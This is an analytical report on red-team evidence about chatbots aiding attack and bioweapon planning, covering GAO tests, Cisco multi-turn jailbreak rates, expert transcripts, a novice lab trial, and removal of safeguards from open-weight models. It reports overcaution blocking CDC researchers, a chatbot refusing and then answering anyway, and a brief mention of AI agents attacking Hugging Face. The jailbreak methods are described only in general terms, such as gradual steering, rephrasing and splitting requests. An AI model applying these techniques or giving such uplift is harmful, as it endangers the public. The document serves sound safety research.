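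Walsh says GAO discussed more than 300 prompts with one company, probably OpenAI, since the numbers match. The company's representatives said about a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, but he added that GAO had still got the information it was after.

The few bad answers may have been enough to produce a usable plan, in which case OpenAI can make progress by finding and fixing the weaknesses behind them. Or some of the answers that OpenAI considers acceptable may also have helped. That would be harder to fix, because a chatbot can give many answers that are harmless by themselves but add up to a large part of a plan. To catch this, a company would need to review the whole conversation, and perhaps several conversations from the same account, instead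 of judging each answer separately.

OpenAI says Astra refused the prompts that had led to the three bad responses and, on the rest, generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody outside the company has checked the results. The results are consistent with the improvements reported in Astra's system card, but those figures also come from OpenAI.

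Replaying a fixed list of old prompts on Astra is also an easier test than the original, in which GAO's investigators could change their approach whenever ChatGPT refused. A fairer test would give new investigators the same goal and 12 hours to try whatever they liked.

### Whether the results are out of date

GAO's investigators used the consumer models available that spring, which were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models and said it was continuing to improve its own. The other three companies also said their products had improved since the tests.

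The objection that newer models have since been released is fair, but it applies to almost any careful study of a product that changes every few months. About five months passed between the end of spring and the report's public release. If a newer model were always a sufficient answer, no outside test could count against a company's current product. The companies need to show that the new safeguards work better, ideally with independent evidence.

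In FAR.AI's July study, which included questions about explosives, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the models from Google and SpaceXAI did not. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had better outside support for their claims of improvement. That support was still indirect, because GAO's investigators needed only enough answers for one plan, not a technique that worked on most questions about a subject.

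### What four tests can show

GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests covered a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not be used to compare platforms. GAO tested two chatbots on one scenario and two on the other, so a difference between their plans might reflect the scenario more than the safeguards.

Four successes in four tests are still informative about the group. Suppose that each chatbot had the same chance, p, of giving these investigators a usable plan within 12 hours, and that the tests were independent. The chance that all four would do so is

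p × p × p × p = p^4.

If GAO's investigators had a 50% chance of getting past each chatbot's safeguards, they would have succeeded against all four only about 6% of the time, compared with about 66% if the chance were 90%. Their success against all four would therefore be unlikely if the safeguards usually stopped people like them.

GAO's success against all four chatbots is much weaker evidence about any one company. If three of the chatbots always failed and the fourth failed only 10% of the time, GAO would still have succeeded against all four in one study out of ten. One chatbot could therefore have had much better safeguards than the others without GAO's results showing it.

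The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, ran a larger series of tests on ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Its testers posed as people planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" roughly 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Meta AI assisted in 97% of its responses and Perplexity in 100%. Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine discouraged it only about 5% of the time on average.

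One helpful answer is usually much less dangerous than a complete plan, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often GAO's investigators would have succeeded. But the rates show that the companies' safeguards were far from equal, even though GAO's tests of all four chatbots had the same outcome. Claude did well in the earlier study, but GAO still got a plan out of it a few months later. A chatbot can respond well to most people who mention violence and still help someone who persists.

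### Senator Hassan's response

Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027. She has announced that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. She wants companies to strengthen safeguards before they release a model, update those safeguards regularly and report illegal activity to the police. She is also considering whether to require more rigorous safety testing.

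Before she received the report, Senator Hassan had helped introduce legislation against chemical, biological and cyber attacks in which foreign adversaries use AI, according to her office. GAO's tests concern a different danger, since its investigators used commercial chatbots to plan attacks with a bomb, a drone or firearms.

Her description of the results goes further than the evidence. She said that a terrorist could log on and "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. GAO's investigators did this, but they relied on their own experience and outside sources. How quickly an untrained person could do the same is unknown. She also said that, unless Congress acts, it is a question of "when, not if" someone will use AI to carry out a major attack. GAO's four tests did not measure how likely such an attack is.

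The tests do give good support to her demand for reporting to the police, because every chatbot's safeguards reacted to the investigators' requests. OpenAI already makes some such reports. In a post on 30 October, it said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. It also announced new limits on what ChatGPT says about violence and weapons. The number of referrals is OpenAI's own figure and doesn't show how many dangerous users the company missed or how many of the people it reported were harmless.

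## Biological weapons: what chatbots reveal and whether it helps

GAO left biology out of its tests, but biosecurity experts had been questioning chatbots about it since at least 2023, sometimes at the companies' request. In early 2026, some of the experts shared more than a dozen of their conversations with reporters. The chatbots had explained how to obtain genetic material, turn it into a weapon and use it in public places, according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

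### What the experts saw

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested an unreleased chatbot for its maker in summer 2025. It gave him a plan for making a pathogen more dangerous and releasing it among the public without getting caught. Relman was chilled that it answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product, so outsiders can't check whether the released version does the same.

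Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared conversations he had with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, sometimes as himself and sometimes posing as someone else with an innocent reason to ask. Gemini ranked threats to livestock by the damage they could do, and Claude produced a recipe for a toxin. ChatGPT said it would not help with one question because the answer would be too easy to misuse, then answered it. Refusal training had apparently taught the model to recognise dangerous questions but not to refuse them reliably.

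Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He thinks companies should withhold a wider range of biological information from the public and share it only with approved users.

The transcripts show that chatbots could give these answers, but not how often they did. The experts chose which conversations to share, and nobody has said how many harmless ones they left out. The experts, like GAO's investigators, also had experience that a novice would lack.

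The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could do the laboratory work, which he compared to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together, but he also worried about experienced people.

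### The companies' replies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all said the conversations lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm. Google added that its biologists had reviewed the Gemini chats, which came from an earlier model, and found only publicly available information. It also said its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. An anonymous scientist had made one of those requests and received 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus from Google's Deep Research tool. He said the instructions contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

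As with GAO's tests, the objection to Google's reply is that a chatbot can save an attacker time even when the information is public. The companies' claim about missing detail is a better defence, but outsiders can't easily judge it because the experts and the newspaper withheld the most dangerous passages. Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, said there is "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. She is right, but a transcript alone can't show whether an answer only sounds plausible or gives a person what they would need.

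The reporters also found a weakness in how companies retire old models. Anthropic had adjusted Claude to refuse questions about a particular threat to crops. When the reporters asked about it, Claude refused but suggested continuing with an earlier version, which answered in detail. Sanderford said the switch was deliberate, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. The switch makes sense when the older model knows much less about the subject, but here it seems to have supplied at least some of what the newer one withheld.

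### Cisco's tests and the 88% figure

In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at Cisco, which makes networking and security products, had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges. According to Digital Trends, the researchers gradually steered each conversation towards biological weapons until the chatbot gave potentially dangerous answers. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

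Some coverage, including the headline of Constantin's (2026) *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, put a success rate of 88% next to this finding. The number matches the highest rate in a broader study that Cisco had published in May. That study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The 88% is not a success rate for biological weapons, because the tests covered many kinds of forbidden content, including hate speech and profanity.

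Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single messages and measured the share that succeeded as attacks. They also ran 1,456 longer conversations across the 15 models, in which the attacker could answer a refusal by rephrasing the request, breaking it into parts or escalating slowly. These conversations contained 6,986 attacks. The share that reached the attacker's goal ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for the weakest model.

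| Model | Successful attacks, single message | Successful attacks, longer conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Tested only with single messages, GPT-5.4 seemed almost as robust as Claude Opus 4.5, but it failed more than twice as often in longer conversations. Amazon's three models, however, did better in longer conversations, probably because the two sets of attacks differed in more than length. Attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded about 45 percentage points less often when the model was set to reason before answering.

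The study tested models without the content filters that companies add to their finished products. Companies rely heavily on these filters in biology, so the products may do considerably better than these rates suggest. The study also averaged only about 97 conversations per model across many subjects, which leaves few on any one subject, and several attacks within one conversation are not independent tests. Cisco sells security tools for AI systems, so it benefits if customers think the built-in safeguards are weak.

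The five-turn result is more relevant to biology. It is consistent with AISI's experience that skilled testers eventually get past the guardrails, and with OpenAI's internal tests, which by 2024 had reportedly shown that extended questioning could draw more dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT. Finding out whether such answers would help anyone requires laboratory work.

### A trial with 153 novices

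The best public evidence comes from a randomised controlled trial. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 77 of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet.

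The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a type common in gene therapy instead of a dangerous one. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff graded the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could do for a novice without that safeguard.

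The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 9.1%, and the study would have been reported as showing that AI helped.

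Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, many more than did. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

The AI group did somewhat better on the steps leading to the goal. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. To use this information, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. The table gives each result as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so 1 means no effect.

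| What is compared | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three central tasks, direct count | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three central tasks, combined model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical single task, combined model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The last line, which is the estimate people usually quote, suggests that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The probability of any improvement was 85.5% under the statistical model. The team designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered result.

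The trial also suggests some reasons the help was so limited. Chatbots gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more heavily did no better in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold and move things. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped them.

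### What the trial rules out

If 10 in 100 novices could do a laboratory task with the internet alone, the trial's estimate implies that about 14 could do it with both the internet and a mid-2025 chatbot, with a plausible range of 7 to 26. This result is compatible with the chatbots giving no help and with them more than doubling the number of novices who succeed, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they could turn most amateurs into competent virologists.

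Small gains could in principle add up. If a project had three independent steps and AI made each one 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance of finishing all three would rise by a factor of

1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 ≈ 2.9.

The combined model shows no sign of this, since its estimate for the three central tasks together is 1.32. One possible reason is that the steps aren't independent. Someone careful enough to complete the hardest task will usually complete the easier ones too, so help with those changes little.

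The trial was easier than a real project because participants had a stocked laboratory, did simplified versions of some tasks and never had to join the steps into one continuous project. But the AI group was held back by having only four hours of training in using AI and no chance to study between sessions, whereas a determined person could spend months learning to get better answers. The trial also stopped at producing a virus. If Kuhn is right that turning a virus into a weapon is often the harder part, the trial left out the stage where the transcripts seemed most useful to an attacker.

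The biggest limitation is the age of the models. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, which would remove one of the obstacles the novices met, but better text may help less with the manual skills that people learned from videos.

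The trial was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that published the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The forum had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication, but had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. Because the trial was registered in advance and graded blind, the team had little room to shape the main result in the companies' favour.

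### How the developers rate their own models

OpenAI rates each model's biological and chemical abilities under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A "High" rating means, roughly, that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August 2025 and has given the GPT-5.6 models the same rating, Digital Trends reports. But OpenAI said at GPT-5's launch that it had no definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm.

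The "High" rating is therefore a precaution. It is compatible with a trial that found little or no benefit for novices but could not rule out a doubling. News reports overstate the rating's meaning when they treat it as a measurement of what users have achieved.

A risk report from Anthropic treats the production of "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat from the creation of new ones. The distinction is useful because the two threats involve different people. Much of the information about known weapons already exists, so a chatbot would mainly help people who lack the skill to use it, and governments may already have vaccines or tests. Creating a new weapon would take research that few people can do, but there might be no defence ready. Hong's trial provides evidence about novices and a known sequence, but almost none about new weapons.

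The company's strongest claim, made in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), is that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. This goes well beyond what Hong and colleagues measured, but the two findings don't conflict. Fable 5 is about a year newer than most of the models in the trial, and Anthropic's post focuses particularly on sophisticated actors, including state weapons programmes. However, the claim rests on Anthropic's own assessments. A controlled comparison with trained biologists, working on harmless tasks outside their speciality, would be a good independent check.

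### People who have asked

Only a few dozen biological attacks have occurred since 1970, most of them fairly small, and most experts still think a catastrophe is unlikely. There is some evidence that people with bad intentions now consult chatbots. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of preparing a toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. An investigator told the New York Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information already accessible online.

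According to the Journal's investigation, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in summer 2025. Specialists who later read some of the conversations judged parts of them dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts involved. Many of the people may have been just curious, and the total doesn't show how many could have acted on the answers.

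The cases Anthropic has described involve research more than idle questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and five of its case studies concern biology. According to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the users got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. None of them used Fable 5 or a Mythos model.

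It is uncertain whether these users wanted weapons. Research on a new vaccine can look much like weapons research, and the company says it erred on the side of caution in every case, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Some of the people it banned may have been doing legitimate work and hiding their location for other reasons. The cases are also one company's selection of its most notable findings, so they don't show how common such use is.

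Still, these cases, like the remarks by Kuhn and Palacios, suggest that the people most likely to benefit from a chatbot already have training, equipment and a reason to ask detailed questions. A possible reason, according to Hong and colleagues, is that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question. If so, the trial studied the group that was easiest to recruit and perhaps the least dangerous.

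Chatbot refusals are also only one of the barriers to making a biological weapon. Companies that sell synthetic DNA often screen orders for dangerous sequences, which may stop someone whom a chatbot has helped. A study in *Science* found that AI design tools could produce thousands of variants that the screening software missed, but it also proposed a fix. Many scientists think that existing measures are sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). Their view is more convincing if governments maintain those measures, but US budget requests for biodefence fell by nearly half in 2025.

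### The cost of blocking biology

Strict safeguards can hinder people who protect the public. During an outbreak of hantavirus, a disease that people usually catch from rodents, Claude's restrictions got in the way of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen, according to Digital Trends' account of the Journal's story. When a chatbot refuses, such researchers lose whatever it would have added to their other tools. If trained people gain the most from AI, that loss is greatest for the users whom society would most like to help.

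A classifier that checks only the topic can't distinguish these researchers from an attacker with the same training. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

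OpenAI and Anthropic have handled this trade-off differently. OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to let their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on the models. The company relies more on extra checks for sensitive questions and on action against accounts. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent them to a weaker model instead. It says the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

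That choice is relevant to the complaint that companies release models before their safeguards are ready. Anthropic released Fable 5 before it had a precise biology classifier, but it restricted access to nearly the whole subject in the meantime. The burden fell on students, patients and doctors, who got worse answers for about two months, rather than on potential victims of an attack. A company can do this only for a subject most of its customers can manage without.

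On 7 August, Anthropic announced a classifier that had reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the rules that define forbidden content, asked experts inside and outside Anthropic to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users should now get Fable 5's own answers to most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology.

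The 85% figure measures convenience. A more accurate classifier could produce an improvement that large, but so could a more permissive one. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would still "generally" catch harmful requests and professional research with dangerous uses, which is much vaguer than the figure for convenience. An outside test of how many dangerous questions each version misses would show whether the change reduced safety.

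Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to the weaker model, now Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for drug development and much research on outbreaks. Anthropic addresses this through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets approved professionals use Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive safeguards for biology. This is close to what Esvelt recommended, and it would probably have served the CDC's researchers better than either a refusal or unrestricted access for everyone.

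Verification works less well against a scientist with a real post and bad intentions, or against a state programme that can supply convincing credentials, so the company would still need to monitor approved users. Verification also does nothing about open-weight models such as Kimi.

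## Open-weight models whose safeguards can be removed

A company can vet its users only while it controls the computers that run its model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights. After that, nobody can recall the model the way Anthropic recalled Fable 5.

A private copy also runs without the company's classifiers, account bans and log review. Refusal training comes with the download, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that anyone who can change the weights can often undo it easily. For models with dangerous abilities, the institute calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

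Many people use open-weight models through a website or a cloud service, whose operator can add classifiers and close accounts just as OpenAI does. The largest open models also need expensive hardware. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes running that Chinese model on data-centre chips in the cloud. Someone without such chips would have to rent them, which leaves a billing record. But a company that rents out servers has little reason to read what its customers' models write.

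### The Financial Times test

In May 2026, the Financial Times used a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, which republished the story. The Financial Times ran its tests with Alice, an AI safety group. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack in a crowded building, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

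AISI's expert needed only ten minutes to jailbreak the weaker of the two systems in its 2025 comparison, but the company could later fix that jailbreak. Someone who alters an open-weight model so that it stops refusing can share it with people who have no technical skill, and they can use it without having to jailbreak it.

The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The download count probably overstates the number of users, because one person or automated system can download the same file repeatedly. Many users may just want a chatbot that will write adult fiction or discuss computer security without refusing. The creator also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

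The test shows that the safeguards on a downloaded model are close to optional, but it provides almost no evidence of uplift. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024 and is far less capable than current models. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more capable models without classifiers gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory.

Google told the newspaper that this kind of removal is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its own models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it does not release models it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk sufficiently. Both companies rely on checks before release, which is sensible because they can do little afterwards. The checks need to cover what the model can do once its refusals are gone, since some users will have that version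 within hours.

GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts the tool, said it allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security researchers overall. Alice did not tell Meta, Google or GitHub about its findings before sharing them with the newspaper. That would be a serious omission for a flaw in a hosted chatbot, but the developers could not repair the copies of these models already in circulation.

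### Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found in July that it could jailbreak two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The jailbroken models gave Mindgard's researchers instructions for making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations, the BBC reported on 29 September in a story that Albanian Daily News republished as *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026). Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that once the jailbreak works, the model "will talk about any topic" and offers unprompted suggestions on other harmful subjects, which would make it a universal jailbreak. Mindgard has not shown that any of the answers would work.

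Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later and published a blog post on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot replied only after the BBC had asked the company for comment. Moonshot then said that it welcomed outside testing, was discussing the findings with Mindgard and had begun an internal review. In an email asking Mindgard for more details, Moonshot wrote that its model had generally shown "a high refusal rate for these types of requests" in its own evaluations. This could be true without contradicting Mindgard's findings, since a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply when jailbroken.

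The BBC's story does not say whether Mindgard tested Moonshot's hosted service or downloaded weights, but two details suggest it tested the hosted service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Mindgard sent its first email that day, so it had probably tested K3 Swarm before anyone could download the model. Mindgard also said a jailbroken K2.6 might let hackers run code on the model's computing resources and reach the internet from there, which would matter much more if the model ran on Moonshot's machines than on the hacker's own.

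If Mindgard did use the hosted service, its findings are mainly about how well Moonshot protects its own product, and Moonshot can improve that protection as OpenAI or Anthropic would. Someone who has the weights doesn't need Mindgard's jailbreak, and no fix by Moonshot would hinder them.

### What the models refuse before anyone alters them

A downloaded model's built-in refusals may deter casual misuse, so their strength still matters a little. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and sent it 30 openly malicious hacking requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved developing exploits without any stated bad intent. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both harmless and dangerous uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The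 Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. GLM-5.2 seems to detect an openly malicious request but miss the same work when it looks like an ordinary technical job. Amazon's researchers found roughly the same with Fable 5.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested but much more often than the American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' classifiers switched on and GLM-5.2 on its own. The comparison therefore reflects what users of each model would encounter, but it is weaker evidence of whose refusal training is better. CAISI also notes that it only tried prompting. Removing the refusals altogether would yield more answers, so its figures are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

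### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one general index of ability. In May 2026, it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The gap varies by task, and its *Open-weight models* puts the gap at about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-built furniture.

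AISI compared the hacking ability of two Chinese models with that of older closed models. It tested them on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, including one that requires 32 steps to attack and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
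| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

AISI summarises this as a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. That range slightly understates DeepSeek's gap on the 32-step network, where V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months earlier and wasn't the best closed model for hacking even then, so the gap there must be longer than seven months. However, AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

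Developers' own claims tend to make the gap look smaller. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private so that developers couldn't train on it.

It is also unclear whether open models will keep up. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and the institute says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. If the usual gap held, open models would repeat those jumps between August and November. Kimi K3 had not repeated them in July. It failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-development tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in 20 on average. But K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed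 it in one of ten attempts.

### What a safeguard on closed models is worth

Suppose a closed model with perfect safeguards acquires a dangerous ability in January, and open models acquire it four to seven months later. By some point between May and August, anyone with suitable hardware can get the same ability with no safeguards. The closed model's safeguards have therefore delayed misuse by four to seven months.

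This limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can achieve alone, however good their classifiers become. It also means strict safeguards do little good for abilities that open models already have. If Anthropic is right about Kimi K2.7, those abilities include finding the flaws in Amazon's report.

AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer. A software company may write a patch in days, but hospitals and small firms often take months to install one, so a seven-month delay is much more useful than a four-month one. In biology, the delay might not be long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

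The illustration assumes that the open model is as useful to an attacker as the closed one it matches, but its lower price may make it more useful. AISI estimates that, at the companies' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs, though each would get less far.

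Cheap attempts matter most when a model succeeds only occasionally. If K3's one success in ten reflects a true 10% chance, ten independent runs would produce at least one success about 65% of the time:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

The simulated network had no defenders and didn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm. In a real company, nine failed attempts might well alert the security staff before the tenth.

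### The case for open release

AISI lists the benefits of open weights as well as the dangers. Some kinds of safety research, including work by one of AISI's own teams, require access to the weights. Outsiders who can only type questions into a closed chatbot can't examine what happens inside it, so they have to trust the developer's account or wait for permission to study it.

Privacy is another benefit. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send patient records to anyone, and it can adapt the model to its needs. The developer also can't change or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Open models may matter even more to people under repressive governments. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, calls open models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism, and accuses the top AI companies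 of trying to stop a technology that would empower the public.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to work out what had happened after OpenAI's agents attacked it. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, gave the BBC this example but accepted that such models might reach malicious users. He and Garraghan want more effort put into identifying and prosecuting people who misuse AI.

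The benefits and the risks both arise because a developer can't see what people do with a model they run themselves, or take it away from them. This keeps a hospital's patient records private and lets a dissident keep using the model, but it also hides an attacker's requests and lets a criminal keep using it. Prosecution helps only after somebody has noticed the crime, and private use of a model leaves the police with less evidence than an account with OpenAI would.

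Some benefits of open-weight models don't require the most capable models to be open. A model a year behind the best is good enough for summarising patient records and for many kinds of research. The case for opening the most capable models is stronger for defence, because a defender who has only last year's model may face an attacker with this year's. Developers can instead give vetted defenders access to closed models, but then the developers decide who qualifies.

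In July, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run such models, also opposes a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

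Such a ban would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals would ignore it and people in other countries would keep their copies. Amodei's main worry about China is that its government could use powerful AI for military superiority or repression, and he points out that this danger exists whether or not anyone publishes the weights. His position leaves open who decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, which sells closed models, has an interest in a low threshold, while Nvidia profits from a high one.

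### Protections that stay with the model

Keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data is a more durable protection than training the model to refuse, because users can remove refusals. OpenAI filtered out some of this material for its gpt-oss models. In the best-known test of this approach, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, trained several models from scratch, and then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. They showed no loss of ability on other subjects.

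These models had only 6.9 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to systems the size of Kimi K3. The small models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. The protection would therefore hinder a novice who doesn't know what to look for more than an expert who already has the right papers.

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a different doubt, telling the Financial Times that a model trained without dangerous material may be too "naive" to notice when someone is using it for harm. That would be a drawback in a hosted chatbot, which is supposed to recognise bad intentions. It matters less once somebody has removed the model's refusals, because the model will then help whether or not it recognises the harm.

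Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because the skills needed to break into software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it.

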